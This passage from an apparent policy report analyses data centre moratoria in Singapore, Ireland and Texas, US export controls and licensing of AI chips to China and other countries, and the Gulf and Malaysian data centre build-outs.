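| Energy source | No fixed green share | At least 50% from approved green sources |

The first call attracted more than 20 proposals. In July 2023 the agencies chose four, from Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Together, the four projects were allocated 80 MW, less than one of the eight buildings at Abilene needs. The agencies considered energy efficiency and what each project would add to Singapore's economy and its position as a hub for international data traffic.

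The green energy condition in the second call is much harder to meet than the efficiency limits. Singapore has little room for solar farms and no significant wind or hydroelectric power, so developers have to consider options such as hydrogen, ammonia or biomethane. A company willing to pay for expensive fuel has an advantage, although the competition isn't formally an auction. The government can also use the call to create demand for a fuel industry it wants to develop.

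### Less building, or building somewhere else

Singapore provides the clearest evidence that a pause moves data centres elsewhere. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had about 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 market trackers counted more than 1.3 GW there, including planned sites and those under construction. Johor has cheaper land and more power than Singapore, and is close enough to serve many users there with little delay. ByteDance has rented a lot of capacity in Johor, and also won a share of the capacity in Singapore's first call for data centre applications.

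The timing complicates this explanation, because much of Johor's growth came after Singapore had officially ended its pause, when demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Some companies would surely have chosen Johor anyway for sites of several hundred megawatts, which would be hard to fit into Singapore. The pause probably started the shift, and the later competitions kept it going because they offered so little capacity. A developer who needs 300 MW gains little from the end of a moratorium if the government then offers 80 MW to the whole industry.

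The environmental case for Singapore's pause also weakened as developers built in Johor, Malaysia, instead. The pause slowed the growth of Singapore's own emissions and electricity demand, but Malaysia generates a large share of its power from coal, so a data centre could easily cause more emissions in Johor than it would have in Singapore. Malaysia has since tightened its own conditions for data centres, so developers may not be able to rely on it indefinitely.

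In Ireland, the halt seems to have slowed growth after a delay. Consumption kept rising while companies filled the capacity they had already reserved, then grew more slowly as they used it up. Changes in demand may explain part of the slowdown, and it's hard to know how many of the missing projects went to other European countries. But a four-year halt in such a popular market very likely reduced how much developers built around Dublin.

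It is too early to find a similar effect in Texas. Most of the projects under audit would not have been running this year anyway, and many would never have been built. If the commission lets verified projects connect soon after its December meeting, the main harm will be a delay of a few months for the finished sites, plus any delay to the Batch Zero results. A moratorium lasting through the 2027 legislative session would be more serious, because developers choosing sites now could go to other states before Texas settles its terms.

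All three pauses made existing permits more valuable. The property consultancy CBRE put vacancy in Singapore's data centres at about 1% in early 2024, with rents among the highest in the world. As a hypothetical example, if a pause raised rents by $50 per kilowatt per month, the owner of a 100 MW data centre would earn an extra $60 million a year without adding servers, and its tenants would have few alternatives. Singapore's shortage of land would have kept rents high even without a pause, but the government prevented newcomers from entering the market and pushing rents down.

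A pause can still be useful when a government is about to change the rules. If Texas had announced stricter terms for 2027 and kept approving projects in the meantime, developers would have rushed to sign under the old terms. Stopping new approvals for a few months prevents this. The pause need not apply to sites that have finished every other step. ERCOT could have inspected those 17 first and let the ones that passed switch on while it audited the rest.

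## Chip export licences and quotas

The United States can stop a data centre in most of the world by refusing an export licence for its chips, whereas Texas, Ireland and Singapore could pause data centres only on their own territory. The US government has changed its licence terms several times in two years. In January 2025 it adopted quotas for most countries, then dropped them that May before anyone had to comply. In January 2026 it made older chips easier to sell to China, and in November it tightened the rules for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

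### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A chip can go from there to a server factory in Mexico and on to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule still places it under US export law. The rule covers goods made abroad that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC relies on American machinery, and its customers rely on American design software. Morrison Foerster notes that the version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide.

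US export controls still apply after the first sale. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and a change of user or use within a country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence. For example, a Malaysian company would need permission from BIS to sell its old Nvidia servers to a Chinese company in Malaysia, even though no American would take part and the servers would not leave the country.

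Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, its destination and who controls the buyer. BIS measures performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack has a TPP of about 40,000.

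The headquarters test for chip buyers dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A company anywhere in the world needs a licence for advanced chips if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The test covers more than 20 places, of which China is the one that matters for AI. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland therefore needs a licence that an Irish company there doesn't.

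### How BIS decides

An application names the chips, the quantity, the recipient and the intended use. BIS reviews it with other departments, including Defense, State and Energy. The regulations set a review policy for each combination of chip and destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they are expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and many companies don't bother to apply. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way, though the regulations may set conditions that every applicant has to meet.

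BIS can change these positions quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments first. FERC, by contrast, issued its June 2026 orders eight months after Energy Secretary Wright's proposal.

Separate licences are inconvenient for an operator that buys chips every few months. Since October 2024, data centre operators in certain countries have been able to apply for advance approval as a "validated end user". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, the operator must first meet strict physical and cyber security requirements, and exporters can then ship to it under one general authorisation. The government checks the operator thoroughly once instead of checking each shipment, and in return gains some influence over how the operator protects its chips abroad.

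### Quotas, licences and negotiated allotments

News reports often call any limit on chip exports a quota, but a developer needs to know which kind of limit it faces.

A quota is a ceiling that the government sets in a published rule before anyone applies. Once buyers in a country have used it up, the next one gets nothing, however harmless its project. A case-by-case licence covers one transaction, and BIS may have no limit on the total it approves. A negotiated allotment is a volume that a government or company obtains by bargaining, as the Gulf states have done, and it depends on what the recipient promised in return.

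A developer benefits from buying early under a quota, before other buyers use it up. It has to satisfy officials about its security and customers to get a licence. It needs the support of a government that has something to offer Washington to get an allotment.

### The arithmetic of the Diffusion Rule

The United States has adopted only one general country quota for AI chips, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS reasoned that because training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, it could let most foreign buyers have modest amounts while keeping the largest clusters in countries where theft or diversion was unlikely. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers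 that training produces) of the most advanced closed models, since a company could otherwise have trained a model in a permitted country and exported the result.

BIS admitted that the policy had a drawback, since companies outside the United States might discover uses for AI that American ones would miss, and they would need many chips to do so.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, had an exception from the licence requirement, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes along with another for small orders. Countries under an arms embargo could expect refusal. Most others, from India to Switzerland, faced caps in TPP:

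| Who the cap applied to | Cap in TPP | Divided by 15,824 |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the small-order exception, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 H100s |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 H100s |
| One pre-approved national operator in one country, by the end of 2026 | 5,064 million | 320,000 H100s |

Small orders didn't count towards a country's cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. A pre-approved operator's allowance started at 633 million TPP, equivalent to 40,000 H100s, and rose by the same amount every quarter. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could also seek a "universal" approval that covered many countries. It then had to keep most of its compute at home or in allied countries.

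Because the caps were set in TPP, they allowed fewer chips of each new generation. A Blackwell GPU has about 40,000 TPP, so a country could have imported 19,750 of them over three years. At 2.5 kW of facility power per GPU, they would use 49 MW, a third of what one building at Abilene needs. The largest pre-approved operator could have installed about 127,000, which would use 317 MW. In a country with a spare gigawatt, the quota would have been a much tighter limit than the power supply unless several such operators built there.

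The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected to this "country-by-country quota system". SIA (2025) called the rule poorly calibrated and complained that it covered mainstream products and older chips regardless of their use or the size of the buyer's cluster. But a cap of 1,700 H100s a year is generous for a university, and it seems unlikely that many ordinary users would have reached it.

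Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the date when exporters generally had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026. During those 18 months, companies weren't sure which older requirements still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) had to explain that the licence requirement for Chinese-controlled companies predated the Diffusion Rule and was still in force.

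### Opening the Chinese market to older chips

For China, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limits cover AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

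The exporter has to certify, with supporting data, that:

- its total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States
- the sale won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users
- the recipient will screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, though it may test a sample.

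If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the first condition would let it send up to 500,000 to China. This is a volume limit within a case-by-case licence. Unlike the Diffusion Rule's caps, it rises with American sales of the same model, so it stops rising once American customers have moved on to newer chips, even if Chinese demand keeps growing. It also applies to each product separately, so a supplier with two suitable models has two limits. BIS relies on the seller for the figures, although it says it will routinely check them.

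The easier treatment covers only chips shipped from the United States. Reexports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Beijing than for its own site in Malaysia. One possible reason is that officials can track shipments more easily if they all leave from American ports after testing.

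### A tariff or an export tax?

The January policy also let the government take a share of the sales. That month President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff applies to sales to China because the export rule requires the seller to bring Taiwanese-made chips to the United States for testing before shipping them on. It exempts chips for American data centres, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

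At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the tariff would be $7,500, and 500,000 chips would bring in $3.75 billion.

The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the tax didn't single out exports. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

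Critics regard the tariff as in effect an export tax, because companies can't sell to China without paying it. Its defenders reply that it is an import duty, which Congress has clear power to authorise, and that nobody has to sell to China.

The critics seem right that the tariff is in substance an export tax. Customs law normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that the importer re-exports, but this tariff raises money from chips in transit. Its legal form still gives the government a much better defence than it had for an August 2025 arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from sales of weaker chips to China, because that payment involved no import.

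A court may not settle the question soon. The companies that pay the tariff have the best grounds to sue, but they also need the licences, which the administration could refuse if it lost the case.

### Approved, not shipped

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control law to publish records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved, or about 26%. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, dates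 the approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the approvals for seven buyers, which add up to 572,000 chips:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
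| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

Seven of the nine figures, covering five companies, are exactly 75,000. The companies are unlikely to have arrived at the same number independently, so officials may have capped how many chips each company could buy from each supplier, a limit that doesn't appear in the January rule. If so, ByteDance and Tencent doubled their allowance by applying for chips from both suppliers.

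Under the 50% limit, AMD would have to ship at least 600,000 chips of a single model to American customers to deliver 300,000 of them to China. AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so the limit could stop it from delivering everything BIS approved, unless the approvals cover several models.

Four of the approved buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the department listed some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences. The committee also objects that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that may be fronts for chip smuggling.

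Counting each chip as one H100, these approvals come to more than 17 times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule quotas would have allowed an ordinary country over three years. But the tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". According to EconoTimes, Nvidia has said that it stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences. The records don't show whether any of the approved chips arrived later, so they don't support adding 879,868 chips to an estimate of China's compute.

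Beijing also controls this trade. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officials had told agents not to let H200s into the country, and later that month that the government had given a few large companies conditional permission to import them. Like the local electricity discounts for data centres that use domestic chips, these controls are meant to sustain demand for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Beijing also has reason to worry about building an industry on chips that Washington could cut off again.

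A sale therefore has to pass through several limits:

chips delivered = the smallest of (chips the US licenses, chips Beijing admits, chips the supplier will ship)

If BIS licensed 880,000 chips, Beijing admitted 300,000 and Nvidia could supply 400,000, China would receive 300,000. Licensing another 500,000 would not increase that number. The tariff also reduces the number of chips that Chinese companies want to import, because it raises the price.

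### The March 2026 draft

While BIS was deciding on sales to China, the administration was working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Press reports in March 2026 described a draft with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, under which buyers above the higher one would have to invest in the United States. If the chips were Blackwell GPUs, 1,000 would need about 2.5 MW and 200,000 about 500 MW. The investment requirement would therefore have applied only to very large campuses.

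The draft let a buyer exceed 200,000 chips if it invested enough, so it was more like published terms for negotiating an allotment than a quota. A country with a lot of money and few chips would probably have done better under the draft than under the Diffusion Rule, which let it no more than double its cap. Poorer countries with cheap power would have found it harder to meet the investment condition.

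The draft doesn't seem to have become law. In November BIS added licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, which would have been unnecessary if a worldwide system of steps had already covered them. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions neither the steps nor an investment requirement.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent remote access to advanced chips they couldn't buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian operator, for example, could import Nvidia chips without a licence and sell a company in Beijing remote access to them.

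The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes that route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company from China or another embargoed country. The bureau reviews these applications case by case.

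Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell GPUs, which need only 0.75 MW. A data centre operator can rent a Chinese customer four GB200 racks of 72 GPUs each without a licence, but needs one to rent out a fifth. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting the customer three racks in each of two linked buildings.

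The requirement also covers a later change of use. If an operator uses a data centre to serve European customers and then replaces them with a Chinese AI company, it must apply for a licence even though the chips arrived lawfully and haven't moved.

A Chinese company now faces these starting positions:

| How it gets the chips | BIS's starting position |
|---|---|
| Buys H200s from the United States for use in China | Case by case, if the exporter gives the certifications |
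| Buys Blackwell GPUs for use in China | Presumption of denial |
| Buys advanced chips for its own data centre abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP from someone else's data centre abroad | Case by case |
| Rents less than that | The new rule requires no licence |

There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance, whose business depends on such a system, could benefit a great deal. The exception will be hard to police, because GPUs used to rank videos can also be used to train language models, and operators don't normally monitor what their customers compute.

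The rule's text says that it took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, and that only data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies before then have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) instead puts the effective date 90 days after the announcement. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way.

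That threat should be effective against an operator that wants to keep expanding or will soon need to replace its chips, but less so against one that already has all the chips it wants for the next few years. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of past deployments, so some operators may be reluctant to apply and draw attention to theirs.

### Five more countries

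The November rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because, according to BIS, the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt only if the supplier reports the transactions, and they still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each want to put 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in neighbouring buildings in Johor, Microsoft's supplier files a report and ships them, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait, perhaps for months. The rule is meant to prevent smuggling, but it also gives American cloud companies a head start over local ones that Malaysia's government cannot remove.

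BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, demote them in the export control system or blacklist the companies involved. This pressures foreign governments to police their own data centres.

The rule also makes it harder for a country under these limits to design its own AI chips and order them from TSMC. Existing rules require chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have grounds to think otherwise, and BIS has now reduced the ways a designer in a country subject to licensing can overcome that presumption.

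The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The office that processes applicants' licences may therefore not be the one that decides the policy.

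The timing was also political. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the rule with the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a few days earlier, which increased concern about Chinese access to chips in Southeast Asia. Johnson reports that American policymakers are scrutinising a business associate of Huang's at the data centre company Megaspeed, who reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of those chips may have reached China. But officials almost certainly began work on the rule before that week, since it runs to 132 pages and Wiley calls it "long-awaited".

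### The case for and against quotas

The United States now controls AI chips mainly through licences and has no general country quota. There are still some strong arguments for quotas.

One reason to use quotas is that they limit the total number of chips a country can import. Suppose 20 companies in one country each apply for 10,000 chips, and each application looks harmless. An official who judges them separately may approve all 20, leaving the country with 200,000 chips that its government could seize or that one company could buy up. With a quota, the exporting government has to decide in advance whether it is comfortable with that.

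Quotas are also public. Foreign governments, competitors and Congress could read the Diffusion Rule's caps and argue about them. When BIS approved the export of nearly 880,000 chips to China over six months, the public learned the total only because a committee chairman disclosed it half a year later. Nobody outside the government had a chance to comment on the apparent limit of 75,000 chips per buyer and supplier, though it may well be sensible.

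A published cap also leaves less room for favours. An applicant whose licence depends on an official's judgement has a reason to lobby, invest where the government wants or offer it a share of revenue. Under a quota, the applicant can still lobby for a higher cap, but any increase also helps its competitors in the same country.

The main objection to a national quota is that it does not distinguish risky buyers from safe ones. A Polish hospital group and a front company for a Chinese laboratory would draw on similar allowances, and the hospital group would miss out if it applied after the allowance was used up. This was one reason partner governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, which capped exports to many friendly countries.

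Splitting orders can also make caps easy to evade. Under the small-order exception, 30 front companies could each have imported 1,700 H100s in a year. Their combined 51,000 chips would have exceeded the country's three-year quota, but none would have counted towards it. BIS could have investigated such a pattern, but that would have meant returning to examining buyers one by one.

The chip industry objects that customers who can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that Chinese suppliers will use the revenue to catch up. How serious this risk is depends on how good the Chinese chips are. In late 2025 they used more electricity for the same work than even Nvidia's weakened H20. A buyer with cheap power might accept that, particularly if it couldn't get any other chips. For now, though, American companies would probably lose fewer sales under a cap than they suggest, because they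 can sell nearly everything they make to someone else.

A country quota also counts chips by location, although cloud customers can use them from anywhere. With a cap of 50,000 H100s per country, a Chinese company could have rented 10,000 in each of ten countries without any country exceeding its cap. The November rule handles this better because it depends on who uses the compute, but it requires much more information. Officials can count 50,000 chips at a port fairly easily, but they need investigators to find out who ultimately controls a cloud customer in Singapore, and BIS already takes months over some ordinary applications.

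A government could combine licences and quotas by judging each buyer individually and publishing a limit on the total. The January rule partly does this with its 50% ceiling, but outsiders can't check whether a supplier complies, because neither BIS nor the suppliers have to publish how many H200s American customers have bought.

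## States with power but no chips: the Gulf and Malaysia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can offer land and electricity for gigawatt campuses, but they need US permission to fill them with Nvidia's chips. Both have offered investment, security promises and political alignment in return. Malaysia attracted data centres by connecting them to the grid quickly and cheaply, but it has no comparable agreement on chips.

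### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's compute is reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle.

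The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is the national security adviser and the president's brother. Because a member of the ruling family controls the developer and the state owns Abu Dhabi's main utilities, it is hard to imagine anyone refusing G42 land or power. A developer in Ohio or Dublin, by contrast, has to persuade a utility and a regulator that don't answer to its owner.

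The electricity is still a large commitment. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, which implies current national demand of about 20 GW.

By early December 2026, G42's data centre company had finished two buildings with room for 200 MW at the UAE-US AI campus, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings were only entering commissioning, so the campus had little or no capacity in regular use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the company is also about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, another emirate. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 MW at the campus in 2026, which now looks unachievable.

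The buildings took about 19 months from the announcement. Abilene's first building was running 16 months after land clearing began, so the UAE hasn't built unusually fast, although it was at war for much of 2026. Its advantage is that G42 didn't have to wait years for a grid connection first.

### The chip allotment in gigawatts

The two governments also reached a preliminary agreement on chips. Evertiq's *US to allow UAE to import millions of Nvidia's AI chips* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year through 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies most of the rest. These figures come from people who described a draft to reporters.

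At 2.5 kW of facility power per Blackwell GPU, the numbers compare as follows:

| | Blackwell GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Reported allotment, per year | 500,000 | 1.25 GW |
| G42's share, per year | 100,000 | 0.25 GW |
| Reported allotment, 2025 to 2027 | 1.5 million | 3.75 GW |
| Whole campus as planned | 2 million | 5 GW |
| Buildings finished by December 2026 | 80,000 | 0.2 GW |

The finished buildings would hold about two months' worth of the allotment. (If the 200 MW covers only computing equipment, they could hold about 96,000 GPUs.) With Vera Rubin chips, a year's allotment would need about 2.2 GW, so three years' worth would more than fill the campus.

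The reported allotment comes to about 60 billion TPP over three years, roughly 76 times the abandoned Diffusion Rule's cap for an ordinary country.

### From single licences to a standing exemption

The first approvals were much smaller. In September 2025 Microsoft obtained licences for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chips, according to The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025). Microsoft planned to use the licences for Blackwell-generation GB300s. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000 and a GB300 has 40,000 to 60,000, depending on the number format, so the licences probably covered 5,000 to 7,500 new chips, which need less than 20 MW.

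In October the United States issued the first licences under the new agreement, but The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025) reports that none were for G42. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* puts the licences' value at tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that $20 billion of hardware would fill a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, so the tens of billions may be the value of the whole agreement rather than the first batch.

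In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That many chips draw about 88 MW, less than half the capacity of the two finished buildings. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the Emirati ambassador confirmed that the first chips had arrived.

In July 2026 BIS largely replaced individual licences for the UAE with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies can also receive them in the UAE without one: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Others can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide,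 much less time than BIS usually takes to decide on a chip licence.

The rule sets no ceiling on the number of chips. For G42, the tighter limits are now finished buildings and Nvidia's deliveries.

Even with the exemption, approved companies still need a licence for certain uses and users, including companies with Chinese parents, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The November 2026 limit on renting compute to Chinese customers is a control of this type, so it should apply to G42. G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the two must become American companies before then or apply again. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company involves.

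### Saudi Arabia's plans and approvals

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* describes Humain's agreements from May 2025. Nvidia would ship 18,000 GB300s, followed by several hundred thousand GPUs over five years. AMD and Humain would jointly invest $10 billion in data centres, and Amazon and Humain would build a $5 billion "AI Zone".

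According to *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, Humain's plans had grown to about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, with xAI as the first customer of a roughly 500 MW site. If all the GPUs were Blackwells, they would need 1.5 GW. The approval for 35,000 covered less than 6% of the planned total.

Humain now plans more than 6 GW of capacity, and the chips approved in November would use about 1.5% of it. The July rule didn't include Saudi Arabia, so Humain presumably still has to apply for licences as it grows. G42, by contrast, has permission for more American chips than its new campus can yet hold.

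### Building through a war

The war began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Iranian forces fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

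The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials are revising the plan. The first phase will go ahead with more protection, but the remaining capacity will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work on the campus is progressing as planned.

Splitting the campus would require more substations and power lines. It would not necessarily prevent the largest training runs, because each of the five sites, at 800 MW to 1 GW, would be nearly as big as Abilene.

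Work has also continued in Saudi Arabia. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain considers its 6 GW plan on schedule and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

Cheap electricity alone wouldn't justify this risk. Suppose a 1 GW campus in the Gulf pays 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than one in a safer country. It saves about $263 million a year. If the campus costs $30 billion, a yearly chance of just 0.9% that an attack destroys it cancels the saving. (Most attacks would do less damage than that, but they would also interrupt service and raise insurance costs.)

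The Gulf has other attractions, mainly that projects can start early and governments will pay for much of the construction. State-backed companies can also accept risks that a private investor wouldn't, because their owners want an industry to replace oil. Their decision to keep building is therefore weak evidence that the sites make commercial sense. Humain's search for outside money is a better test, but a modest one, because $2.5 billion would build and equip only about 83 MW by Epoch AI's estimate.

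The war may even have helped the UAE obtain chips. In explaining the July rule, BIS says the country played a key role in advancing American interests during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

### Malaysia's own permits

A data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor needs approvals from two levels of government. States control land, so the Johor government and its local councils decide where a data centre can be built. Electricity is a federal matter, and on the peninsula it comes from Tenaga Nasional, a listed utility whose largest shareholder is the federal government's investment fund. In 2023 Tenaga introduced a fast track that aims to connect data centres in about a year. A federal task force led by the trade and digital ministries coordinates policy.

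Johor became more selective as applications grew. In 2024 it set up a committee to vet data centres, partly for their use of power and water, and rejected nearly 30% of applications in the first few months. In late 2025 state officials said they had stopped approving the types of data centre they considered most wasteful of water.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required anyone who exports American AI chips, or moves them through the country, to get a permit from the trade ministry and give 30 days' notice. The rule is aimed at smuggling and doesn't apply when a Chinese company uses chips that stay in Johor.

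American rules also left room for Chinese companies to get advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. The South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* reports that subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia may have received Nvidia's best chips for almost a year before BIS clarified its rules in May 2026. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

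### After the November licence requirement

Lenders reacted before the United States published its rule. On 13 November, three days before publication, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Malaysia had attracted RM123.5 billion, roughly $30 billion, in data centre and cloud investments in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*.

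The new rule may not be the only reason for the pause. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns, and that projects relying on Chinese demand are the most exposed. A 100 MW data centre can hold about 40,000 Blackwell GPUs, but without a licence its operator can obtain only about 300 to serve Chinese companies. An owner who built the site for a Chinese tenant has to obtain a licence or find another tenant.

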